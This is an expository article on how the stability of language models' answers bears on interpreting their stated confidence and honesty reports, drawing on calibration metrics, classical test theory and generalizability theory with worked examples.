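# Answer stability and the trustworthiness of language models' self-assessments

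## Answers, self-assessments and measurement error

A language model is a computer program that continues the text it is given, called the prompt. People ask these models questions, and to judge how far to trust the answers, they also ask the model how confident it is, whether it stands by an answer, or whether it is being honest. A self-assessment is anything a model reports about its own answers or dispositions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) gives practical reasons for collecting self-assessments. They come through the same text interface as the answers, so outsiders can obtain them even from closed models, whose internal computations are kept private by the companies. A confidence figure could also help a reader choose which of many answers to check.

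A language model may give a different answer when a question is repeated, reworded, or has its answer options reordered. Answer stability is the degree to which a model gives the same answer, in meaning, to the same question under conditions that should not matter. Low stability raises the question of whether a model's self-assessment of its answer can be interpreted. This question is partly about language models and partly about measurement, which psychologists have studied for more than a century.

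### From prompt to answer

A model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step it computes a raw score for each token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation starts again on the longer text. The formula has one adjustable setting, the temperature T. If zᵢ is the raw score of token i, then its probability is

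pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A low temperature stretches the differences between scores, so that the leading token takes nearly all the probability; a high one shrinks them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this out for four candidate tokens with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their tokens are the possible next steps of a customer-support system, but they might as well be the four letters of a multiple-choice question:

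| Option | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| B | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| C | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| D | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Each column is an answer distribution, and a run (one response generated from a fixed prompt and fixed settings) is a single draw from it. Someone who asked the question 100 times at temperature 1 would see A about 64 times and B about 20 times. At temperature 0.5, they would see A about 87 times and might well conclude that the model was more confident, although the raw scores are the same at both temperatures.

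Longer responses are harder to analyze. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of twenty tokens. Many of these sequences express the same answer in different words, so the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that express it. And because each token becomes part of the input for the next, sampling one unlikely token early on can change the rest of the response.

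At temperature 0 the formula would require division by zero, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, though small differences in how a provider's machines do the arithmetic can still make two runs differ. Some models no longer offer a temperature setting. According to Nette's developer documentation page *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject any request that sets a temperature, while Gemini silently ignores the setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* also lists the sampling settings as removed. Anyone who wants the answer distribution of such a model has to estimate it from repeated runs.

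An answer can change because the model is run again, which draws a new sample from the same distribution, or because the question is reworded, which changes the raw scores and therefore the distribution. Rewording can change the answer at any temperature, including zero.

### Kinds of self-assessment

In early 2026 the psychologist Jon-Paul Cacioli put 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, to 33 models. As Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, sets out, the prompt asked for a letter and then for a number from 0 (pure guess) to 100 (certain). An invented question will do to show the format:

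> Which of these metals has the highest melting point?
> (A) Iron (B) Platinum (C) Titanium (D) Tungsten

A reply in the required form has two lines, "Answer: D", which is correct here, and "Confidence: 95". The 95 is a verbal confidence, a probability or rating that the model states in words or figures. It is a different quantity from the probability the model gave the token D, and Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, caution that the two need not be equivalent. The model generates the 95 as tokens, like any other output, with the letter already in its input, so the confidence figure has a distribution of its own.

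A second format replaces the number with a decision. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) followed each answer with two choices: KEEP or WITHDRAW the answer, and BET or NO_BET that it is correct. In one item, the model is asked whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger, then given both choices. The key measure is the difference between the withdrawal rates for wrong and right answers. A model that keeps everything or withdraws everything has a difference of zero, and its choices don't help a user find the errors. In one task, the self-assessment comes before the answer, and the model can answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter.

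The evidence suggests that these formats are not interchangeable. Across the twenty models that took both of Cacioli's tests, how well a model's keep-and-bet choices separated its right answers from its wrong ones did not predict how well its 0–100 confidence ratings did so (a rank correlation of .00). DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers in the battery, yet its confidence ratings on MMLU separated right from wrong fairly well. The two tests also used different questions, so format may not fully explain the difference.

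Two further kinds of self-assessment do not concern whether an answer is correct. In a report of honesty, the model states whether it believes what it has just written, or whether it has misled the user. In a report of disposition, it describes how it generally behaves. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) collected such descriptions on questionnaire scales with names like boldness and deference. Both kinds are harder to check than the 95 given for tungsten, which an evaluator can judge using an answer key. To check a report of honesty, an evaluator first has to establish what the model believes, for instance by a belief consistency check, which puts the same neutral question repeatedly. To check a report of disposition, the evaluator needs a record of the model's behaviour to compare it with.

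### Scoring stated confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five of them and gets four right, then states 60% confidence on the other five and gets two right. Researchers would score these figures in several ways.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Here, 80% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right, as are 40% of those given with 60% confidence, so the model is overconfident at both levels.

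Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes calibration in one number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes computing it by sorting predictions into equally wide confidence bins, taking the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. In the example, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20 and the bins hold equal numbers of predictions, so the ECE is 0.15.

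The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given at 90% scores 0.81 and a right one 0.01, and the ten answers average 0.225. A model that stated 60% every time, its overall success rate, would score 0.24, which is only slightly worse. It would also have an ECE of zero, even though its stated probabilities would not help identify the errors.

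That constant 60% lacks discrimination, the power of confidence to separate right from wrong answers. The usual measure is the Type-2 AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has six right and four wrong answers, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and equal confidence in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fleming and Lau (2014) calculate the same quantity another way in *How to measure metacognition*. They treat each confidence level as a cut-off, plot the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it, and take the area under the curve.

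Confidence ratings can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be very poorly calibrated. Servajean and Servajean imagine a respondent who gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. The AUROC is 1, but anyone who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled. A general preference for high or low ratings doesn't affect the AUROC, as *Measuring metacognitive performance* explains, and for some purposes that is an advantage. On MMLU, Cacioli found AUROCs from .498 for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to .806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

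A difference between two such AUROC values may reflect only a difference in how well the respondents do the task itself. Servajean and Servajean tested three models on three two-way classification tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.9 between AUROC and d′, a standard measure of how well a model tells the two classes apart. To correct for this, they recommend dividing meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, by the actual d′. The ratio gives the fraction of the available information that the ratings use, and their models scored from about 0.65 to 0.90. In one comparison across models and tasks, AUROC and this ratio gave opposite rankings.

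### True score, error, reliability and validity

A bathroom scale is a useful model for the rest. Someone who steps on it three times may read 70.2, 69.7 and 70.4 kg. Classical test theory, the oldest branch of the mathematics of testing, treats each reading X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average that an unlimited number of independent repetitions would give. The errors average zero and have no correlation with the true scores. Reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences between the things measured:

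reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

If the weights of a group of adults have a standard deviation of 10 kg and the scale's error has a standard deviation of 2 kg, reliability is 100/104, or 0.96. On the same scale, reliability falls to 4/8, or 0.5, for a team of jockeys whose weights have a standard deviation of only 2 kg. Reliability is therefore a property of a set of scores from a particular population, not a fixed property of the instrument.

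A true score can differ from the actual value of what is being measured. If a scale adds 5 kg to every reading, its true scores are 5 kg too high, but its reliability is unchanged. The error reduces validity, the degree to which a score supports the interpretation put on it, but only for some interpretations. The scale's readings can still support the claim that Anna is heavier than Ben, but not the claim that Anna weighs 75 kg.

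The classical account applies fairly directly to language models. Asked several times about the melting points, a model might give 95, 90, 95 and 85, and its true score would be the long-run average. The evaluator has to choose whether to average over runs alone or over runs and wordings together. This choice matters because, at temperature 0 with a single wording, the figures may agree perfectly even though another wording would have produced quite different ones. Generalizability theory extends the classical account by dividing the error into variance components, one for each source of variation, such as runs or wordings. A true score can also be inaccurate, since a model that always gives 95 has a true score of 95 even if it is wrong half the time.

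Some error comes from outside the model. In the first version of his atlas, Cacioli used software that recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it could find no number in the response. This happened on 980 of 1,500 questions for GPT-oss-120B, whose confidence ratings appeared to distinguish correct from incorrect answers barely better than chance, with an AUROC of .530. The AUROC was .800 on the 518 responses that remained after the correction, though these were not a random sample of the questions.

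Psychometricians use "reliability" to mean a share of variance, but the word has other meanings in work on confidence. A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting accuracy against stated confidence. One component of the Brier score, also called reliability, concerns calibration too, and its best value is zero. Fleming and Lau list "reliability" among the names for discrimination. A model's confidence figures could lie exactly on the diagonal of a reliability diagram and still vary so much from run to run that their psychometric reliability was poor.

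### The claim in its strong and weak forms

The strong form of the claim is that unreliable answers make self-assessments uninterpretable. A self-assessment is about the model's answer or the belief behind it. If the answer changes with the order of the options or on a second run, the argument goes, no single answer counts as the model's own, so a report about "its answer" has no definite subject. Testing theory seems to support this, since textbooks commonly teach that a measure cannot be valid unless it is reliable. On this view, a confidence of 95 in tungsten is meaningless if a trivial rewording would have produced platinum. An assurance of honesty is also meaningless, because the model has no settled belief for it to match or contradict. Evaluators would have to show that answers are stable before interpreting any confidence or honesty result, and set aside the results for which they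 could not.

The weak form holds only that unreliable answers limit what anyone can conclude from self-assessments. Error in either the answers or the self-assessments weakens the observed correlation between them (attenuation), and a single run supports less than the average of many. The data might therefore support a claim about a model's confidence over a thousand questions but not a claim about its confidence on one. Self-assessments can also be unstable themselves. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that switching between equivalent prompts changed stated confidence enough to alter decisions that depended on a threshold. An evaluator who held the weak view would measure such shifts and narrow the conclusions accordingly.

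The strong and weak forms of the claim need different kinds of evidence. Under the strong form, a self-assessment cannot be soundly interpreted when the underlying answer is unstable, so a single counterexample would refute it. The weak form is a matter of degree and has little content until someone quantifies the variation.

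## What it means for an answer to be stable

Measuring how much a model's answers vary requires first deciding what counts as a change. Suppose a model receives the melting-point question four times and replies "Tungsten", "D", "Tungsten, which melts at 3,422 °C" and "Platinum". These are four different answers if compared character by character, but only two if compared by meaning, because the first three all choose tungsten.

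To define stability exactly, fix a question and a set of conditions that should not affect its answer: several wordings, say, several orders of the options and any number of runs. Draw conditions from this set at random, collect the model's answers and group those that mean the same. If group k holds a share pₖ of the answers, two independently drawn answers agree with probability

A = Σₖ pₖ²

A is the stability of a model's answer to a question over a given set of conditions. It is defined only for that set, since a model can score 1 over repeated runs of one prompt and much less over rewordings of it.

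### When two answers mean the same

With multiple-choice questions, the evaluator should compare the content of the chosen options and ignore their letters. If tungsten moves from option D to option A and the model switches its reply from D to A, its answer has not changed.

It is harder to tell whether two free-text answers are the same. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, count them as the same if each entails the other, given the question. The question is needed because "Paris" on its own states nothing, so it can't entail "The capital of France is Paris". In their illustration, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The probability that two sampled answers agree is 0.42 if all three wordings count as different answers, and 0.82 if the two Paris answers count as the same.

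Kuhn and colleagues used a classifier trained to recognize entailment to judge whether answers had the same meaning. Checked against 300 hand-labelled responses, it was right 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found that such classifiers can make a stable answer look unstable when one correct version is much longer than the other. For pairs such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital, the mean similarity score was only 0.29. A common alternative is to compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text, but this can miss real instability. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in a correct answer, so that the two versions contradicted each other, the embeddings still had a mean similarity of 0.91.

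Hoche and colleagues would instead ask whether two answers give the same fact in response to the question. This is a better rule for stability than strict mutual entailment, which would separate some answers that any user would treat as the same. For example, "Tungsten, which melts at 3,422 °C" entails "Tungsten", but the shorter answer does not entail the longer one.

Evaluators also have to decide how finely to sort wrong answers. If the right answer to a sum is 14, a model that answers 12 on one run and 15 on the next has changed its answer but not its score. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) sorted answers to mathematics problems both by whether they were correct and by the number given. The stronger models looked fairly stable on the first measure, but the numbers they gave still varied. The definition above requires treating different wrong answers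 as different.

### When two prompts ask the same question

One candidate rule is that two prompts ask the same question if they have the same complete answers and the same short reply makes the same claim in response to each. The first condition draws on an influential view in the philosophy of language, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Questions*, that the meaning of a question is the set of propositions that count as answers to it. A later version of this view admits only complete answers, which divide up the possibilities without overlapping. The second condition is needed because "Who smokes?" and "Who doesn't smoke?" have the same complete answers, since a full list of the smokers also settles who doesn't smoke, but the reply "John" makes opposite claims in the two cases.

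Faghih and colleagues turned such a rule into a procedure. They had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases of benchmark questions and then reject any that could not replace the original in the same context or that carried different assumptions. A separate classifier checked that each paraphrase and its original entailed each other. Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the procedure on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

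Even a few per cent of paraphrases that change the question matter when the measured instability is itself only a few per cent. Faghih and colleagues report a mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the majority result across paraphrases. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini had a mismatch rate of 2.66%, which fell to 1.35% when GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase. For Llama 3 8B, a much less stable model, the rate fell only from 13.68% to 13.10%. Some of the apparent instability of the best models therefore probably came from paraphrases that had changed the question, although the stricter filter also left fewer paraphrases per question, which may explain part of the fall.

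Another safeguard is to try the rewordings on people. If people change their answers too, the rewording has probably changed the question's meaning. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) took this approach with questionnaires on sexism and morality, and judged the models' consistency against the range found among human respondents.

### Test-retest, parallel-forms and internal-consistency reliability

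*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) adapts three forms of reliability from psychology to language models. Test-retest reliability is consistency across independent runs with the same prompt and settings. Parallel-forms reliability is consistency across prompts that differ in wording or format but not in meaning. Internal consistency is agreement among different items meant to measure the same underlying characteristic.

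*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) measures the first two, using names borrowed from the physical sciences. It measures repeatability by asking each question about H5N1 bird flu 30 times in the same words, and reproducibility by asking it in five different ways. Both scores are average similarities between embeddings, so a high score does not rule out contradictory answers.

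Re-running a model is only partly like retesting a person. A person may be tired, remember the earlier answers or have really changed. When a model is re-run with everything fixed, usually little varies except the random draw, so *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) avoids the term "test-retest" for it. Each retest needs a new session to avoid something like memory. If the evaluator repeats the question within one conversation, the first answer becomes part of the prompt, and the model may repeat it simply because consistent conversations are common in its training text.

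Internal consistency compares answers to different questions, so it falls outside answer stability as defined here, and neither is good evidence of the other. A model could say on every run that tungsten has the highest melting point of any metal and, asked separately, say on every run that platinum's is higher. Both answers would be stable, but they would contradict each other. Answers can also be internally consistent but unstable. The 2026 paper *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* examined models that grade other systems' work and found that a standard coefficient of internal consistency stayed high in several settings where the grades shifted considerably with the prompt.

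### Measures of stability

If a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the chance that two runs agree is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. In practice the evaluator has only a sample of answers and should count the pairs that agree. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) does this, defining consistency as the share of answer pairs that agree. Ten answers that split 7, 2 and 1 make 45 pairs, of which 21 + 1 + 0 = 22 agree, or 0.49. Squaring the observed shares and adding them would give 0.54, which is too high because it pairs each answer with itself.

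Some agreement is luck. A model that picks evenly at random among four options agrees with itself a quarter of the time. If C is the agreement expected by chance, the corrected figure is

(A − C) / (1 − C)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. With A = 0.54 and C = 0.25 it comes to 0.39. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a version of this for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Their outcome consistency for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)². Two runs both succeed or both fail with probability p² + (1 − p)², and correcting this for a chance level of one half gives exactly their formula. A task that succeeds 70% of the time scores only 0.16, although two runs have the same outcome 58% of the time.

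The share held by the most common answer, 0.7 in the example, is easier to interpret. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, calculate it across paraphrases. This share doesn't depend on how the remaining answers are divided. If the top answer has a share of 0.6, the agreement rate is 0.52 when one other answer holds the remaining 0.4, and 0.40 when four other answers hold 0.1 each.

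Many studies instead count the questions that received more than one answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), for instance, found that 15–30% of questions did so when paraphrased. This percentage depends heavily on how many times the evaluator asks each question. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two attempts differ with probability 0.18, but ten attempts include both answers with probability 0.65.

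### Accuracy, determinism and confidence

Two runs that each score 70% can differ in correctness on anywhere from 0% to 60% of the questions. They differ on 60% when the 30% that one run gets wrong does not overlap with the 30% that the other gets wrong. Very high accuracy guarantees some stability, since two runs that each score 95% can differ in correctness on at most 10% of questions.

Faghih and colleagues found a mismatch rate of 23.12% for the small model Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with no change in accuracy. They attribute such results to gains and losses that cancel out. That may not fully explain this result, because answers were labeled correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a switch between incorrect and not attempted also leaves accuracy unchanged.

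A model can also be stable and wrong. Flouro and Chadwick, who work for a company that compresses models, asked a small model in ten different wordings which planet is the largest. Before compression, its answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and the most common one made up 20% of its replies. After compression, its most common answer was the sun, which made up 60%.

Determinism is a property of the procedure that produces the output. Under the four-option distribution in the previous section, with 63.7% on A at temperature 1, two runs have a 0.47 chance of agreeing. Greedy decoding returns A every time, which raises agreement to 1 but hides the spread. For this reason, Lin (2027) warns in *From Prompts to Constructs* that the setting with the highest reliability may be the least representative of ordinary use. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate instability. If a rewording moves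 one of two options from 51% to 49%, the greedy answer switches to the other. Small numerical differences can disturb repetition at temperature 0, and even perfect repetition may have a trivial cause. In the 2026 workflow, Lin notes that some research software stores a reply and returns it when it receives the same prompt again.

A model's stated confidence is separate from the stability of its answers. A model could answer tungsten in a hundred runs out of a hundred and state 60% confidence each time, or give four different metals across the runs and state 95% for each. Researchers use agreement among sampled answers to estimate uncertainty, and Kuhn and colleagues found that measuring how much the answers varied in meaning predicted accuracy better than the comparable methods they tried. But as the planet example shows, a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer will look certain by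 such estimates.

### Hard cases

*Questions* gives the example "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?", which can be read as a request for a country or as a yes-or-no question. If a model replies "Spain" on one run and "Yes" on the next, both replies may be correct, and the change is not an error because they answer different questions. It does show that the model resolves the ambiguity inconsistently. An evaluator can measure that inconsistency separately, then rewrite the prompt so that it has only one reading. Any variation that remains after the rewrite counts as error.

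A paraphrase can also change what a question presupposes, meaning what must be true for it to have a correct answer. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) explains that particular words and constructions introduce presuppositions. For example, "Does the minister still take bribes?" presupposes past bribery, while "Does the minister take bribes?" does not. These are different questions, so a different answer does not count as instability, but it is inaccurate if the model fails to reject a false presupposition. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B on false claims, with its reasoning mode off, fell from 72.7% to 15.5% as the presupposition grew stronger.

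A model that always picks option A has perfect test-retest reliability as long as the options stay in the same order. If an evaluator shuffles four options at random, the model's answers agree in meaning only a quarter of the time, the chance level. This change in content counts as error even though the letter stays the same. An evaluator who never reorders the options, or who compares letters, will miss this error.

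New information can make it correct to change an answer. In a standard false-belief task, the model must predict what someone who has not looked inside a closed container will guess is in it. If the container becomes transparent, the person can see the contents, and the correct prediction changes. Lin's 2027 review lists failures on this variant among the effects of "seemingly trivial" alterations. By the definition used here, the alteration is not trivial, and a model that keeps its old answer is too stable. A user who only asks "Are you sure?" has added no relevant fact, so changing the answer in response would normally be an error.

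An opinion question may have no correct answer, but its answers can still be stable or unstable. Lin describes a study in which GPT models appeared to hold moral preferences, such as saving more lives, and a later study in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of those preferences. The labels have no moral content, so anyone who wants to attribute the preferences to the model has to count the reversals as error.

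A user who asks for café names, by contrast, may welcome a new suggestion on each run, so the evaluator can treat the whole distribution as the answer. A 60/40 split between two names is stable if it remains 60/40 under rewording, even though two runs give the same name only 52% of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested 42 models on 30 open-ended prompts, with four paraphrases of each, and found that responses were only 0.04 less similar across paraphrases than for the original prompt. This suggests that rewording changes the responses little, but the similarities were measured with embeddings, which can miss a change in an important detail.

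## Generalizability theory and reliability coefficients

An agreement rate pooled across wordings, option orders and runs shows how often a model's answer changes, but not which of those conditions caused the change. This matters because averaging over more runs reduces error from random sampling but not from wording. Generalizability theory, or G theory, separates these sources of error and predicts how much a different design would reduce each.

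### From one error term to several

Classical test theory combines all sources of error into a single term, E, which Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser proposed dividing in a 1963 article. With Harinder Nanda, they extended their approach, generalizability theory, in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992), Brennan calls the book authoritative but generally too difficult for beginners.

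People who use a score rarely care about the exact conditions that produced it, since a different examiner or a different day would have served as well. In generalizability theory, a facet is a set of such interchangeable conditions, and the universe is the whole collection of conditions that the investigator would accept. The average score over that universe is the universe score, which takes the place of the true score. Each defensible universe has its own universe score. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that no definition of a repetition is correct for every purpose, so the investigator has to choose one and state it.

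G theory also doesn't require parallel forms of a test to have equal means, as many classical results do. It assumes only that the forms are random draws from the same universe. One form may therefore be harder than another, and G theory estimates that difference in difficulty as a source of error.

Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, describe a study of disaster survivors that shows how a single error term can obscure the sources of error. Two interviewers each questioned 20 survivors, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance between survivors was 1.84. Raters disagreed little about particular survivors (0.27), but the two interviewers drew quite different accounts from the same person (1.82), and the unexplained remainder was 1.58. With one interviewer and one rater, the reliability of the scores was 0.33. Even an unlimited number of raters, all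 scoring the work of one interviewer, would have raised reliability only to 1.84/(1.84 + 1.82), or 0.50.

### A model for questions, wordings, orders and runs

Suppose an evaluator puts a set of multiple-choice questions to one language model. Each question appears in several wordings and several option orders, with several runs of every combination, and each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The evaluator wants to know which questions the model can usually answer, so the questions are the object of measurement, the things that the scores are meant to tell apart. (With models as the object, the same data would have a different reliability.) The score on a single call is

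X = μ + q + w + o + qw + qo + wo + qwo + r

where μ is the overall average and every other term is a deviation from it that averages zero. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances, the variance components, add up to the total variance of the scores. The values in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Component | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Question, σ²(q) | Differences between questions in how often the model gets them right over the whole universe | 0.120 |
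| Wording, σ²(w) | Wordings that raise or lower scores on all questions alike | 0.002 |
| Order, σ²(o) | Option orders that do the same | 0.003 |
| Question × wording, σ²(qw) | Wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others | 0.025 |
| Question × order, σ²(qo) | Option orders that do the same | 0.020 |
| Wording × order, σ²(wo) | Wordings whose general effect depends on the option order | 0 |
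| Question × wording × order, σ²(qwo) | Effects peculiar to one question in one wording and order | 0 |
| Run, σ²(r) | Differences between runs of an identical prompt, and anything else the equation omits | 0.030 |

The total is 0.200, which is the variance of right-or-wrong scores for a model that is right about 72% of the time. The square root of the wording component is about 0.045, so a typical rewording moves overall accuracy by four or five percentage points. The question × wording component is more than ten times as large as the wording component. A new wording might make the model get the question about tungsten wrong and one about copper right, which leaves accuracy unchanged. The cancelling gains and losses that Faghih and colleagues describe would appear in the question × wording component.

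Two facets are crossed if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other. Runs are nested within prompts, because the third run of one prompt has no particular connection to the third run of another. If an evaluator rephrases a general instruction, such as "Answer with a single letter", and uses each version with every question, wording is crossed with question. A paraphrase of a question's own text applies only to that question, so wording is then nested within question, and the evaluator can estimate only the sum of σ²(w) and σ²(qw), here 0.027.

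Evaluators also need to define option order carefully. If an order is a fixed rearrangement of the printed options, a model's preference for option A helps on questions whose right answer lands there and hurts on the rest, so the preference appears as question × order variance. If the evaluator defines an order by the position of the right answer, the same preference appears in the order component.

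A facet is random when the evaluator wants to generalize beyond the conditions used, and fixed when every repetition of the study would use those same conditions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats questions and prompts as random but temperature as fixed, reasoning that evaluators choose a temperature deliberately, like a dose. Fixing a facet moves its interaction with the object out of the error and into the universe score. In Brennan's running example, a test of writing ability, reliability rises from .74 to .88 when the essay topics become fixed. The scores are the same, but the investigator has given up any claim about how the examinees would write on other topics.

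The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (2026) applies the distinction to benchmark questions. It separates benchmark accuracy, for the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, for the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. At least one facet must remain random, since fixing them all would make the error zero by definition.

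G theory uses two kinds of study. A G study collects data and estimates the variance components. A D study (D for decision) uses those estimates to project the reliability of other designs, such as one with more wordings and fewer runs. Brennan recommends crossing all the facets in the G study where possible, because an investigator can combine crossed components to project a nested design but cannot separate components that the G study has merged.

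### The two coefficients

Averaging over n independent conditions divides the variance they contribute by n. If the evaluator averages each question's score over W wordings, O orders and R runs of every combination, the variance of the relative error is

σ²(δ) = σ²(qw)/W + σ²(qo)/O + σ²(qwo)/(WO) + σ²(r)/(WOR)

This counts only the error that changes how the questions compare with one another. A wording that lowered every question's score by five points would leave their ranking intact. It would still make each score wrong as an estimate of how often the model gets that question right, so the variance of the absolute error includes the remaining components:

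σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(w)/W + σ²(o)/O + σ²(wo)/(WO)

The generalizability coefficient Eρ² uses the relative error, and the dependability coefficient Φ uses the absolute error:

Eρ² = σ²(q) / [σ²(q) + σ²(δ)]

Φ = σ²(q) / [σ²(q) + σ²(Δ)]

For a single call, Eρ² is 0.120/0.195, or 0.615, and Φ is 0.120/0.200, or 0.60. Φ is never larger than Eρ². They are equal when both wordings and orders are nested within questions, because every source of error then affects the questions differently.

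An evaluator needs Eρ² to test whether a model states higher confidence on the questions it more often gets right, because that test correlates two sets of scores. Testing whether the model is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence requires Φ, because that test depends on the levels of the scores. Sources do not always use the coefficients' names consistently. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, at one point uses "generalizability coefficient" for a ratio that is Φ by Brennan's definitions, because its error includes the differences in difficulty between test items.

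Some decisions depend only on whether a score is above a cut-off, such as whether the model gets a question right more than half the time. For these, Shavelson and Webb describe a version of Φ that adds the squared distance between the average score and the cut-off to the top and bottom of the fraction. In the example, that distance is about 0.22, and the coefficient for one call rises from 0.60 to 0.68. The increase is reasonable because scores far from a cut-off rarely fall on the wrong side of it. But the coefficient can be high even when the questions do not differ at all, so a high value is not evidence that the scores distinguish between questions.

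### Spending 32 calls

An evaluator who can afford 32 calls per question might send one prompt 32 times. The wording and the order never change, so W and O are both 1, and only the run component shrinks:

Eρ² = 0.120 / (0.120 + 0.025 + 0.020 + 0.030/32) = 0.72

The same 32 calls could cover four wordings in four orders, with two runs of each combination:

Eρ² = 0.120 / (0.120 + 0.025/4 + 0.020/4 + 0.030/32) = 0.91

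| Wordings × orders × runs | Calls per question | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.615 | 0.60 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 1 × 1 × 32 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 4 × 1 × 8 | 32 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 4 × 4 × 2 | 32 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 8 × 4 × 1 | 32 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Rerunning a prompt cannot remove wording error. Even with unlimited runs, Eρ² for the single prompt would not exceed 0.120/0.165, or 0.73, which is lower than the coefficient for four calls that vary both wording and order. This result depends little on the invented values, because the run component is divided by the total number of calls however the evaluator arranges them, whereas the wording and order components shrink only as wordings and orders are added. For a fixed number of calls, replacing repeated runs with new wordings or orders therefore never lowers the projected coefficient, though it barely raises it if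 the wording and order components are close to zero. The main drawback is the work of writing the paraphrases and checking that they preserve the question's meaning, which the formula does not include.

Repeated runs of a single prompt would not reveal the problem. With wording and order fixed, the question × wording and question × order components count as signal, and the average of 32 runs has a reliability of 0.165/0.166, or 0.99. Both 0.99 and 0.72 are correct, because the first describes how well the average predicts another 32 runs of that prompt, and the second describes how well it predicts the model's performance over the whole universe of wordings and orders.

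In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' English, Kishore (2026) reports the same contrast. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely (a median of .93 on a standard agreement coefficient), but a single rating had an Eρ² of only .74 once prompts and models counted as sources of error. Five runs raised it to .78, while four ratings from two prompts and two models raised it to .88. Kishore simulated the data from chosen components, so these results demonstrate the algebra but are not evidence about real models. Messing's test used real answers to MMLU questions to estimate a model's overall accuracy. An evaluator who ran each prompt three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one who followed a D study at the same budget. Much of the D study's advantage came from using the calls on more questions, which were by far the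 largest source of error in that estimate.

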